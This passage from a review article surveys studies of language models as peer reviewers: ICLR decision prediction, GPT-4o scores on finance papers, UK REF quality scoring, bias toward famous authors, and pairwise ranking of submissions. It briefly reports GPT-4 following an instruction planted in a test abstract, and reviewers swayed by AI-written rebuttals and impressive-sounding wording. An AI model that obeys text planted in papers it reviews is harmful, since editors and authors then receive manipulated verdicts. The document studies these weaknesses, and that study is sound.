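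The 81.8% also depends on how the system combines its reviews. The better individual roles reached about 68% to 72%, and a majority vote of all of them reached 75%. Combining only the best three also gave 75%, but adding the default reviewer to those three lowered accuracy to 61%. With results this variable, the best one may be partly due to luck. A deliberately critical reviewer scored 54% and a permissive one 47%, about the same as rejecting every paper and accepting every paper, respectively.

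The individual reviewers did worse when an AI "author" answered their reviews, accepting more of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Sahu and colleagues suspect that the rebuttals swayed the model too easily.

The AI Scientist's current reviewer is simpler. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write five independent reviews of each paper and then decide, as an area chair, whether to accept it. They compared its decisions with ICLR's, and used the NeurIPS 2021 experiment to see how well one human committee predicts another's decisions.

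| | Accept recall | Reject recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| AI reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Sakana AI, the company behind the system, says that the reviewer "matches human performance", which is true of its balanced accuracy, even on the 2025 papers, whose decisions o4-mini could not have seen in training. But the AI reviewer and the human committee make opposite mistakes. The committee rejected half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the AI reviewer accepted half of the papers that ICLR rejected. If the conference accepted 26% of submissions, the AI reviewer would accept 60% at its 2025 recall rates, and only 36% of the papers it accepted would also be accepted by the conference. For the human committee, that share was about half.

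This difference is largely one of strictness, which a single instruction can change. In a smaller test, Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject when uncertain. Its accept recall fell from 0.85 to 0.59 and its reject recall rose from 0.55 to 0.82. It then rejected about as many weak papers as the human committee and identified more of the accepted ones (0.59 against 0.48). These figures have margins of error of about 0.1, and they appear to come from the older papers, whose decisions the model may have seen. They still suggest that the claim of parity could hold with a fairer cut-off.

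Leakage remains a concern because the AI reviewer works from the raw text of PDF files. If the accepted papers were final versions, the authors' names could have revealed some decisions, as in the earlier dataset.

### Why the AUROC figures differ

Published AUROC figures for predicting ICLR decisions run from about 0.63 to 0.87. Part of the spread comes from the models. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) compared several on the same papers from ICLR 2019 and 2021. Scores from Gemini 2.0 gave an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.70, and scores from GPT-5-mini gave 0.80 to 0.81. (These decisions had been public for years, so the models may have seen them.)

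| Judge | ICLR papers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AIPR | 2026, original submissions | 0.82–0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 with a one-paragraph prompt | 2026, original submissions | 0.80 |
| Three models in *When Should Humans Step In?* | 2019 and 2021 | 0.67–0.81 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 2025, including withdrawn papers | 0.75 |
| PaperScorer, page images | 2025–2026, last anonymous version, no references | 0.74 |
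| Gemini and GPT models prompted by Konan and colleagues | 2025–2026, last anonymous version, no references | 0.63–0.69 |
| AI Scientist's reviewer | 2017–2025 | 0.65–0.69 |

The last row isn't comparable with the others because Yamada and colleagues evidently calculated AUROC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. Their figures match the average of accept recall and reject recall, which is what AUROC equals when a judge only says yes or no and ties count as half. Reducing scores to decisions loses information. If AIPR's scores for 300 papers became "yes" at 67 or more and "no" below, its AUROC would fall from 0.82 to 0.75. The AI Scientist's reviewer might therefore be several points better at ordering papers than its AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69 suggests.

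Tuned cut-offs can't explain the differences in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. But they make accuracies harder to compare. In Konan and colleagues' test, the prompted models' accuracy of 63% to 66% reflects a tuned cut-off wherever tuning raised accuracy.

Orals made up a third of the accepted papers in AIPR's sample, but they explain little of its high figures because AIPR hardly distinguishes orals from posters. Based on the counts in its score bands, the AUROC against rejected papers is 0.808 for all accepted papers and 0.794 for posters alone. The mix of papers probably matters more for ReviewerToo, whose sample has few posters and many withdrawn papers. Withdrawn papers may also have raised the Stanford system's 0.75.

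The widest gap is between AIPR and the prompted models in Konan and colleagues' test. The choice of model can't explain it, because GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.82 in AIPR and 0.63 to 0.65 in their test. AIPR's elaborate instructions don't seem to be the main reason either, because a one-paragraph prompt to the larger GPT-5.4 reached 0.80. Konan and colleagues asked for a rating out of 10 instead of 100, which produces more ties, but even reducing AIPR's scores to yes or no lowers its result by only 0.07.

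The remaining possible explanation is the papers themselves. AIPR read the original submissions with their references. Konan and colleagues' models read later versions, in which authors may already have fixed the flaws that reviewers complained about, and without the reference list or any appendix that followed it. Both differences could make weak papers harder to recognise, although neither study tested this. Chance may also have contributed, since the figure of 0.80 comes from only 100 papers. Running the one-paragraph prompt on both versions of the same papers would show how much the version matters.

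## Finance and accounting papers: correctness against importance

The ICLR studies mostly test a single overall verdict on machine-learning papers. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) asked which part of a verdict on finance and accounting papers is informative. Journals in these fields keep their reviews and rejections confidential, so the only public outcome is whether a paper is published. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model can assess a paper's correctness and clarity, but not its importance.

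### Eighteen publications among 276 papers

The finance papers came from the January 2024 meeting of the American Finance Association (AFA) and six 2024 meetings of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation. Both post the papers as presented, so the model did not read later revisions. The main sample has 276 papers and leaves out a poster session for doctoral students.

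A three-sentence prompt asked GPT-4o to referee each paper for a finance journal. The model gave an overall score out of 100 and four scores out of 10:

- **Originality:** does the paper offer a new idea, dataset or design?
- **Significance:** does the question matter, and would the results add much to the field if they held up?
- **Correctness:** can a reader trust the methods, the reasoning and the conclusions drawn from them?
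- **Exposition:** is the paper clear and well organised?

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o score every paper four times in separate sessions and averaged the scores. They then checked which papers appeared in one of the top three finance journals within two years of the meeting, and found that only 18 (6.5%) did.

To relate scores to publication, they used a logistic regression, which models the odds of an outcome (its probability p divided by 1 − p):

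ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × score + controls

The score is measured in standard deviations, so a one-unit increase multiplies the odds of publication by e^b. The controls are the paper's length, its number of authors, whether it came from AFA or NBER, and three measures of the authors' standing: a post at a top-twenty finance school, earlier articles in the three journals, and recent editorial work for them. GPT-4o could see the authors' names, and the measures of standing keep the effect of their reputation from being attributed to the score.

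For the overall score, b was 0.495, so an increase of one standard deviation, only 2.4 points out of 100, multiplies the odds of publication by 1.64. Lu and colleagues express this as an average rise of 2.9 percentage points in the chance of publication, or 44% of the 6.5% base rate. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 0.3 to 5.5 percentage points. If we ignore the controls and assume the scores follow a bell curve, this b corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64, near the bottom of the range for ICLR.

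The table gives b for each score, entered one at a time. An asterisk marks values that differ from zero at the 5% level.

| Score | GPT-4o, finance | GPT-4o with a referee guide, finance | GPT-5, finance | GPT-4o, accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.50* | 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.56* |
| Correctness | 0.69* | 0.76* | 0.68* | 1.51* |
| Exposition | 0.67* | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.27 |
| Originality | -0.07 | -0.19 | -0.15 | 0.90 |
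| Significance | -0.14 | -0.23 | 0.39 | -0.24 |

In the first column, correctness and exposition predict publication, but originality and significance don't. GPT-4o also distinguished correctness from significance, as its scores for the two were almost uncorrelated (-0.08).

### The guide, the accounting papers and GPT-5

The referee guide was a published article in which three finance scholars advise that most submitted papers are correct and that the decision often depends on importance. Giving GPT-4o the guide's full text did not make its originality or significance scores more useful, but it did reduce the coefficient for exposition from 0.67 to almost zero, with the same papers and model. The finding about clear writing therefore depends on the prompt, while the finding about correctness held with the guide added.

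The accounting sample had 41 papers from two conferences, and five of those papers were published in a top-three accounting journal within two years. The regression has seven predictors, more than the number of published papers, so its coefficients are very unreliable. Lu and colleagues interpret only the pattern of the coefficients, and even that is unclear, because the coefficient for originality is closer to the one for exposition than to zero.

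Lu and colleagues present their GPT-5 results as evidence that a newer model has the same limitation. GPT-5's correctness score did predict publication, but the coefficient for its significance score was 0.39, not far below the 0.49 for exposition, and the gap between correctness and significance is well within the margin of error. They also ran GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, at minimal reasoning effort, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do when they reason at length.

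### Did the models remember the outcomes?

GPT-4o's training data ended on 1 October 2023, and the first of these papers to be published went online on 28 October. The data could still have shown that a journal had invited a revision, perhaps through an author's CV. Lu and colleagues therefore gave the model each paper's title and authors and asked for its publication status. The model returned the status as unknown for 90% of the papers.

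GPT-4o's other answers look like guesses, since it said "published" or "accepted" for 10.4% of the papers that remained unpublished and 7.4% of those that were published. Controlling for these answers barely changed the coefficient on the overall score (0.47 instead of 0.50). Lu and colleagues also dropped one paper, submitted before the cut-off, whose journal GPT-4o named correctly.

GPT-5's training data ran to September 2024, after some of the papers had come out. The model named the right journal for four papers, and Lu and colleagues removed the two that were online or under submission before that date. Memory probably doesn't explain the main result, although a paper's early reputation may influence a model that can't recall where the paper was published.

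### How firm is the split?

The correctness score predicted publication and the significance score did not, but this doesn't establish that correctness is the better predictor. Lu and colleagues report no test of the difference. Their figures allow a rough one because the two scores are nearly uncorrelated. For GPT-4o, the coefficients differ by 0.83, about 1.9 times the standard error of the difference, which is just short of the usual threshold.

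The study also had little chance of detecting a modest ability to judge importance. With these standard errors, it had an 80% chance of finding an effect only if b was at least about 0.6 for originality or 0.7 for significance, which is as large as the effect it found for correctness. The 95% confidence interval for originality reaches 0.34, or an AUROC of about 0.60. "Carries no information" is too strong, because GPT-4o's originality score was probably not a good predictor here but could have been a weak one.

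The scores were also close together. The overall score averaged 81.9, and most papers fell between 79 and 85. Originality had a standard deviation of only 0.31 points. If GPT-4o had given originality scores of 8 and 9 at random, in proportions that match the actual average, the mean of four scores would still have had a standard deviation of 0.23. Much of the variation could therefore be noise, and Lu and colleagues don't report how closely the four scores for a paper agreed. Such noise would weaken the correctness score nearly as much, so it can't explain the split by itself.

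Selection by the conferences may explain more. If the organisers had already rejected most unimportant papers, the rest would differ less, and even a good judge would struggle to rank them by importance. Organisers presumably look for correctness too, but they may check it less thoroughly than a journal's referees.

The two-year limit could also favour correctness. By then 249 of the 276 papers had not appeared in any journal, and many finance conference papers take more than five years to be accepted. The outcome therefore partly measures speed. A sound, clear paper may need fewer rounds of revision than an ambitious one, so correctness could predict early publication even if importance mattered more in the end. Lu and colleagues say the short window biases their estimates towards zero, but that assumes the delay is unrelated to the quality being scored.

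Their warning against overall scores is also fragile. They argue that an overall score dilutes useful judgements with useless ones, because correctness alone explained publication in the top three finance journals better than the overall score did. But when they counted ten finance journals, the overall score did as well as correctness.

### Publication is not correctness or importance

Nobody checked whether the papers with high correctness scores were correct. In the study, the score predicted what editors published, but editors may have been responding to something that goes along with it, such as careful presentation (the correctness and exposition scores correlated at 0.41). If most submissions are correct, as stated in the referee guide, publication is a particularly weak test of whether a model can find mistakes, and papers with known errors are a direct one.

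Journal placement is also an imperfect measure of importance. A finance paper published in a leading general economics journal would count as a failure here. Five papers appeared in journals outside the ten finance titles, and some of these may have been leading general economics journals.

Li (2026), in *Merit or networks?*, examined what journals reward, using the placement of 5,848 NBER working papers from 2010 to 2015. The quality of execution accounted for 37% of the variation in placement that five measures could explain, the authors' connections for 24%, and the quality of the idea for 16%. This fits the finding that correctness predicts publication better than originality, and suggests that what journals reward may be part of the reason. However, Li's execution score includes the paper's contribution, so it isn't fully separate from the quality of the idea.

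Li measured idea quality with a model trained on economics publications. On test papers, it placed about 70% of ideas in the correct quality tier out of four, compared with about 30% for general-purpose models and 25% for guessing. A paper's text evidently contains information about how journals will value its idea, and the general-purpose models missed most of it. This supports Lu and colleagues, although the trained model may have learned what economics journals like rather than what is important.

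### Other tests of importance

*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) found no such split when it compared GPT-5 Pro's ratings of 45 papers with those of human experts. The papers came from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers, mostly in economics and social science. GPT-5 Pro followed the same guidelines as the experts.

| Criterion | Rank correlation, GPT-5 Pro and average expert rating | Rank correlation between two experts |
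|---|---|---|
| Methods | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Global relevance | 0.43 | 0.13 |

The model agreed with the experts about as well on the last two criteria, which concern importance, as on the first two. The sample is small, and GPT-5 Pro may have been trained on some of the papers or evaluations. The experts also agreed little with each other. If the referees in the finance study agree as little about importance, even an excellent judge of it could not predict their decisions well.

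AIPR's novelty score also predicted ICLR decisions almost as well as its other three working scores. This doesn't refute Lu and colleagues, because a general impression of each paper may have influenced all four scores. Georgantas reports an average correlation of 0.49 among the four. If the novelty score predicted decisions only through what it shared with the other three, its AUROC would still be about 0.70, close to the actual 0.72.

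Direct tests against novelty ratings are more encouraging. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) had six leading models grade the novelty of ideas from ICLR submissions. Their grades separated ideas that reviewers had rated high from those rated low with an AUROC of 0.68, and the result was almost the same whether or not a model seemed to recognise the paper. Across 18 models, the more capable ones did considerably better, which counts against the view that newer models inherit the problem.

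*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83 for one system on two kinds of novelty. But the benchmark uses older ICLR reviews, which the models had probably seen in training. ICLR had also accepted most of the high-novelty papers in the sample and rejected nearly all the low-novelty ones, so the system could have scored well by recognising good papers in general.

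### Journal prestige and famous names

Economics papers vary much more in quality than the conference papers. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) took ten recent articles from each of 100 ranked journals, from *Econometrica* at the top to the *Journal of Wine Economics* near the bottom. They removed author and journal names and had four models rate each article on a six-point scale, as if refereeing for a top-five journal.

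All four models gave higher ratings to articles from higher-ranked journals. Google's Gemma also gave these articles higher scores for originality and rigour, while Meta's LLaMA barely distinguished between articles on either. Originality scores can therefore rise with journal prestige when papers differ enough. But the articles were final versions that referees and editors had helped to improve, so the higher ratings may partly reflect polish.

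Gemma's ratings did depend on the body of the paper. They hardly varied with journal rank when the model was given only 1% of the text, about 120 words, but were clearly related to rank once it was given half or more.

In a second experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave 330 papers different authors and institutions. The table shows how much each change moved the rating compared with the anonymous version. For scale, the last row gives the difference in ratings between papers from low-ranked and top-ranked journals.

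| | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 | LLaMA 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Prominent female economist | +0.29 | -0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Invented male name | +0.09 | -0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Invented female name | +0.10 | -0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | +0.03 | -0.15 | -0.08 | -0.02 |
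| Journal ranked 76–100 instead of 1–25 | -0.47 | -0.61 | -0.58 | -0.27 |

For three of the four models, a famous man's name raised a paper's rating by at least two-thirds of the gap between the top and bottom quarters of the ranked journals. Claude showed no such effect for names, but it favoured MIT. The prominent women's names raised ratings less than the prominent men's. This may reflect differences in fame as well as gender, since invented male and female names received similar ratings.

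Authors' names can sway human reviewers too. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a field experiment in which 65% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance manuscript when it carried an unknown author's name, 48% when it was anonymous, and 23% when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. They caution against comparing the sizes of the human and AI effects, because that experiment used a single unpublished manuscript.

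The finance papers GPT-4o scored included the authors' names, so its scores may have favoured well-known authors. Such bias probably did not produce Lu and colleagues' main result, because none of their three measures of author standing predicted publication in the sample. But those measures are coarse, and scoring the same papers without names would be a better test.

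## Scoring published research for the UK's national assessment

Lu and colleagues could check their model only against publication in leading finance and accounting journals. The UK's national research assessment grades work from every academic field on one scale. Mike Thelwall, who studies research evaluation at the University of Sheffield, and his colleagues have used its results to test language models. The articles in these tests have already passed peer review, and universities chose them as their best work, so very weak papers are rare.

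### Four grades and a missing record

The assessment is called the Research Excellence Framework (REF). For its 2021 round, 157 institutions submitted work from 2014 to 2020 in 34 fields, and about £14 billion of funding depended on the results. According to Thelwall (2025), in *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*, two experts in the field gave each article a single grade for originality, significance and rigour:

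- **Four stars:** world-leading
- **Three stars:** internationally excellent, but short of the highest standards
- **Two stars:** recognised internationally
- **One star:** recognised nationally

The REF publishes how many outputs in each department earned each grade, but it destroyed the grades of individual articles. Thelwall had seen those grades during an earlier project and calculated each department's average for journal articles before the deadline for deleting them. Most of the experiments use this average in place of the individual grade for every article the department submitted.

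### From 51 articles to 107,212

The programme began with 51 articles that Thelwall had written and graded. *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's single scores correlated at 0.38 with those grades, while averages of 30 scores correlated at 0.67. One author's opinion of their own work is a narrow test, but the grades were private, so ChatGPT could not have had access to them.

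Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, covered all 34 REF fields. They took up to 100 articles from the highest-graded departments in each field and up to 100 from the lowest, and had GPT-4o-mini score each article 30 times. The rank correlation between its scores and the departments' average grades was 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, 0.08 in philosophy and -0.12 in clinical medicine. It was generally highest in health and life sciences and lowest in the arts and humanities. Leaving out mid-graded departments made the articles easier to tell apart, so these correlations are higher than a full set of articles would give.

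Thelwall's 2025 study removed this advantage by including 107,212 articles, nearly all those with a reasonably long abstract. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores, averaged over five runs, and departmental averages was positive in 33 fields and statistically significant in 31. Across all the articles, the correlation was 0.420 for GPT-4o and 0.416 for GPT-4o-mini, which cost a tenth as much.

The figure for citation rates was only 0.223, but that comparison probably favours the model. Thelwall had adjusted the citation rates for field and year, so they could not reflect differences in average grade between fields, whereas the model's scores could. Comparing the two within each field is fairer. GPT-4o did better than early citations in 26 of the 34 fields and better than citations counted in late 2024 in 21, with physics the clearest exception.

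### Ask several times, then rank

The researchers give the model the REF's guidelines for assessors, lightly reworded, followed by an article's title and abstract and a request to score the article. They repeat the request in separate sessions and rank the articles by their average scores.

Averaging repeated scores helps because a single score doesn't show how likely the model was to give a different one. Suppose a model gives article A three stars 90% of the time and four stars 10% of the time, while it gives article B three stars 60% of the time and four stars 40% of the time. After one run each, B scores higher only 36% of the time, and the two usually tie. B has the higher average 79% of the time after five runs and more than 99% of the time after 30.

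The gain in correlation follows a formula closely related to Spearman–Brown. If runs differ only by independent errors, averaging n of them multiplies the correlation with human grades by

√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between two runs. The rise from 0.38 to 0.67 on Thelwall's 51 articles implies that ρ is about 0.30. Five runs would then give a correlation of about 0.57, and no number of runs could take it above about 0.70, because averaging can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

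*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) found that weighting each possible score by the probability the model gave it slightly improved the results. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) compared models on 2,780 medical, health and life science papers and found that averaging scores always helped, while reasoning models had no clear advantage.

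The averages still mean little as grades. Langfeldt and colleagues note that a score of 3.05 is almost useless until someone converts it to a rank, such as the top 10% of the articles compared. They tested three models on 58 articles from one Sheffield department, whose staff had privately rated the articles on four levels. Given the full text, GPT-4o produced the same average, 3.17, for an article at the lowest level and one at the highest. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "3" in 95% of its 1,740 runs on PDF files, which left very little variation to average.

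### Why departments are easier to score than articles

Using a department's average in place of each article's grade usually lowers the correlation, because a good department also produces some ordinary papers. Even the experts' own grades correlate imperfectly with departmental averages. In clinical medicine, Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025), in *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, put this theoretical maximum at 0.226. GPT-4o-mini's correlation on 9,872 articles was 0.134, or 59% of the maximum. (With this larger sample, the negative result from the 2024 study disappeared.)

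When Thelwall and colleagues compared each department's average model score with its average grade, the correlation rose to 0.395.

| Department | Grades of its articles | Model's scores, in the same order | Average grade | Average model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 3 | 2.8, 3.2, 3.0 | 2.33 | 3.0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | 2.9, 3.1, 3.3 | 3.00 | 3.1 |
| C | 3, 4, 4 | 3.2, 3.0, 3.4 | 3.67 | 3.2 |

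The ordinary correlation between the model's score and the article's own grade is 0.37 across the nine articles, but 1 across the three pairs of department averages. The second figure is higher because the model's errors on individual articles cancel out within each department, while the small differences between departments remain.

The model in this example can't distinguish better articles from worse ones in the same department. In department A, the two-star articles average 3.0, the same score as the three-star article. The model's scores might only reflect the impressive-sounding topics that department C works on. A high correlation across departments is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge individual articles.

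The example also shows that dividing by the theoretical maximum can give too high a figure. The nine model scores correlate 0.45 with the departmental averages, and the nine grades correlate 0.82 with them. Dividing 0.45 by 0.82 gives 0.55, well above the true figure of 0.37. The division is valid only if the model is no better at recognising departments than its ability to judge articles would imply. Thelwall points out that this assumption must be false in at least one field, where the model's correlation exceeded the theoretical maximum.

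The same caution applies to the programme's highest correlation. Thelwall (2026), in *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality*, added GPT-5 mini, which did better than citations on departmental averages in 31 of the 34 fields, with correlations of up to 0.905. That is impressive for ranking departments, but it doesn't show that the model could tell which of two articles from the same department is better.

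### What the full text adds

Giving the model the whole article has made little difference. On Thelwall's 51 articles, the correlation was 0.67 with the title and abstract and 0.60 with the full text. Langfeldt and colleagues compared titles and abstracts with three versions of the full article and found that none of the four was consistently best, although 58 articles are too few to detect a modest difference. GPT-4o gave higher scores when it had the full text, but those scores agreed no better with the human ratings. Gemini may be different. In *Is Google Gemini better than ChatGPT at evaluating research quality?*, Thelwall (2025) found signs that Gemini 1.5 Flash did better with the full text.

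Thelwall agrees with Langfeldt and colleagues that the scores are guesses, because an abstract rarely shows whether a study's authors carried out their methods properly. ChatGPT's written reports support this view. Given only an abstract, it criticised one study for saying too little about its participants and data coding, although the full article described both. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) cite a study in which ChatGPT's reports on retracted articles did not mention the problems that had led to retraction.

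The similar correlations do not prove that a model with the full text ignores the methods. The articles had already passed peer review, so serious flaws may have been too rare to affect the ranking much. The grades may have depended mostly on ambition and importance, which authors describe in the abstract. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that REF assessors may also rely on the abstract when an article is outside their specialism. In those cases, a model could match their grades without examining the methods because the assessors had not examined them closely either.

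For unpublished papers, the evidence is mixed on whether the full text brings a model's scores closer to reviewers' ratings. Thelwall and Yaghi found that it raised GPT-4o-mini's correlation with reviewers' ratings of ICLR 2017 submissions from 0.38 to 0.46. They also cite an earlier study of the same conference in which it lowered ChatGPT's correlation from 0.28 to 0.09. These reviews may have been in the training data.

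### Tests outside the REF

The method failed on F1000Research, a platform that publishes articles first and then posts signed reviews. Each reviewer approves the article, approves it with reservations or does not approve it. Thelwall and Yaghi converted these verdicts to 1, 0.5 and 0, and chose 250 articles spread evenly across the range from two rejections to two approvals. The average of 30 GPT-4o-mini scores for each article had a rank correlation of 0.00 with the reviewers' scores when the model read the title and abstract, and 0.09 when it read the full text.

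The model almost always chose the middle option. With the full text, 244 of the 250 articles averaged exactly 0.5, including 48 of the 50 that both reviewers had rejected. Averaging can't separate the articles when the scores are almost always the same. A scale with more steps might have revealed some ability to rank them, but the result shows that the REF method does not automatically work elsewhere.

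In *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a different source of expert opinion, H1 Connect, where invited biomedical experts recommend published articles and rate them "good", "very good" or "exceptional". They gave models only the abstracts and first asked them to separate articles recommended by at least three experts from unrecommended articles in the same journal issues. They then asked the models to predict the rating of articles with a single recommendation.

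| | Accuracy, recommended or not | Accuracy, three-level rating |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 53% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 65% | 36% |
| GPT-5, instructions and six examples (best result) | 72% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on experts' judgements | 84% | 46% |

The recommendation task was easier partly because it left out articles with one or two recommendations. An article may also have no recommendations because no expert on the platform read it. Fine-tuning could have taught the model which topics these experts favour, as well as what they consider good work. But topic and quality together were not enough to predict the finer ratings, and even the fine-tuned model got more than half of them wrong.

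Wu and colleagues found little benefit from averaging ten runs. They had set the models' temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, to zero, whereas Thelwall's experiments used the default setting. This may explain why the results differ, since averaging helps only when the answers vary.

### Quality, prestige or citations?

The REF's departmental results are public, so information about which departments did well might have influenced the models' scores. Thelwall thinks this is unlikely to explain the correlations. The model received no author or university names, and it would have had to match each title to a department in one source and find that department's results in another. The positive results on the 51 and 58 privately graded articles also count against this explanation.

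But a model can pick up signs of a strong department without knowing its name. In the 2024 study's best field, articles from the top department, at Imperial College London, were mostly neuroscience, while those from the lowest included studies of employability and of psychotherapists working remotely. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that ChatGPT may prefer technical work with definite findings. The lowest-scoring Imperial article was a large randomised trial which found that a widely used music therapy for autistic children did not work. That result is useful but may not sound impressive in an abstract.

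The wording of an abstract may also affect ChatGPT's scores. Kousha and Thelwall searched the abstracts of 99,245 REF articles for 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "the first attempt". Articles with at least one of these phrases scored 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher on average, depending on the broad subject area. Because most scores are close to 3, this difference can change an article's rank considerably. These articles also tended to rank higher with ChatGPT than their departments' REF averages would suggest. Articles that claim novelty may really be more original, so the phrases may not have caused the higher scores. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) similarly found that, in many fields, long and complex abstracts were more closely associated with ChatGPT's scores than with REF grades.

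Journal prestige is a less convincing explanation, at least in medicine. Thelwall and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation (-0.148) between a journal's average ChatGPT score and its citation rate across the 100 journals with the most clinical medicine articles. They suspect that ChatGPT undervalues work in prestigious medical journals, where authors may describe their findings cautiously because doctors could act on them.

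On H1 Connect, the models' verdicts did correlate with citation rates. An article that the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini recommended had about an 82% chance of a higher citation rate than one it didn't. In the rating task, GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of up to 0.45 with citation rates but only 0.29 with the experts' ratings. They also correlated more strongly with citation rates than the experts' ratings did. GPT-5 may have recognised from the abstract the kind of work that researchers cite. It may also have learned in training which articles had become well known, because those in the recommendation task, and probably those in the rating task, dated from 2010 to 2020.

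### Uses the researchers endorse

None of these researchers recommends replacing experts. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, do not recommend it even though GPT-5 achieved a correlation of 0.82 in one field on departments' statements about their research environment. Thelwall recommends the scores as supporting evidence for experts, especially for articles too new to have citations, and wants those experts reminded that the model is guessing. Thelwall and Yaghi also warn that authors might write abstracts to get higher scores from the model if those scores counted.

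One of two uses that Langfeldt and colleagues suggest within a department is to break ties when too many articles have the same human rating to submit them all. Their data give little support for this. GPT-4o's scores from the full text averaged about 3.1 and 3.2 for articles at the two lowest human levels and 3.6 and 3.7 for those at the two highest. If the model hardly distinguishes the top two levels, it probably can't reliably rank articles within one of them.

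They also suggest asking for another human opinion when the model and the reviewers disagree strongly, for example when an article has a top human rating and a low model score. This is safer but slower. Wu and colleagues likewise favour using fine-tuned models for triage, such as finding good articles that experts have overlooked, and would leave awards and major funding decisions to people.

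## Choosing the better of two papers

When a model gives nearly every paper the same grade, researchers can separate the papers by averaging its grades over many runs, as Thelwall and his colleagues do. Researchers can also show the model two papers at once and ask which is better, so that a model that would have given both a 7 has to choose.

Comparing two papers removes the effect of a judge's severity, because a harsh judge is equally harsh on both. This helps most when different people judge different papers. If one model scores every paper, its severity hardly affects their order, so comparison helps mainly by breaking ties. Comparison can also introduce a new error, since a model may favour a paper for its position in the prompt.

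In an early test, *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote ten pairs of abstracts, with one in each pair designed to be better, for example by reporting an extra result. GPT-4 got six of the ten wrong. It preferred positive results, misread mathematical bounds, was swayed by bombastic language and an algorithm's name, and followed an instruction planted in one abstract. Ten pairs are too few to establish an error rate, some contained deliberate traps, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

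### From choices to a ranking

A large conference has far too many pairs to compare them all. The 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024 that one team studied make 25.6 million pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, estimates a full ranking from a small share of them. It gives each paper i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two equally strong papers each win half the time. The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Suppose a model makes twelve comparisons among four papers:

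| Paper | Results | Share of comparisons won | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | beats B in 3 of 4 | 75% | 2.20 |
| B | beats A in 1 of 4, C in 3 of 4 | 50% | 1.10 |
| C | beats B in 1 of 4, D in 1 of 4 | 25% | 0 |
| D | beats C in 3 of 4 | 75% | 1.10 |

Only differences in strength, θ, matter, so C's can be set to 0. A's odds of beating B are 3 to 1, a difference of ln 3, or 1.10. B's odds of beating C are the same. The model never compared A with C, but the formula gives A odds of 9 to 1, a 90% chance of winning. D won as large a share of its comparisons as A but ranks lower because it faced a weaker opponent.

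### Ranking 7,158 submissions

In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to ICLR 2024 with GPT-4o mini. They gave the model the title, abstract, captions and main text of two randomly chosen papers at a time. They told it to act as an area chair who could accept only one of the two, and to write two sentences on each paper's merits before choosing. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the choices and "accepted" the top-ranked papers, matching the number ICLR had accepted.

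For comparison, they also had GPT-4o mini write three separate reviews of each paper and combine them into a rating from 1 to 10. Most ratings were 6 or 7. The table shows how often other researchers later cited the papers each method selected.

| Selection method | Average citations per selected paper |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini's ratings | 11.4 |
| GPT-4o mini's comparisons, with ICLR's mix of research areas | 19.0 |
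| ICLR's decisions | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o mini's comparisons | 20.0 |

The method also worked with other models. Papers chosen through comparisons by Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 18.3 citations, and those chosen by Claude 3 Haiku averaged 16.8.

With 1,000 comparisons, the selection was about as good as a random one, because roughly three-quarters of the papers would not have appeared in any comparison. Average citations rose steadily up to about 100,000 comparisons, or 28 per paper, and then levelled off. The full run of 3 million comparisons cost about $1,350.

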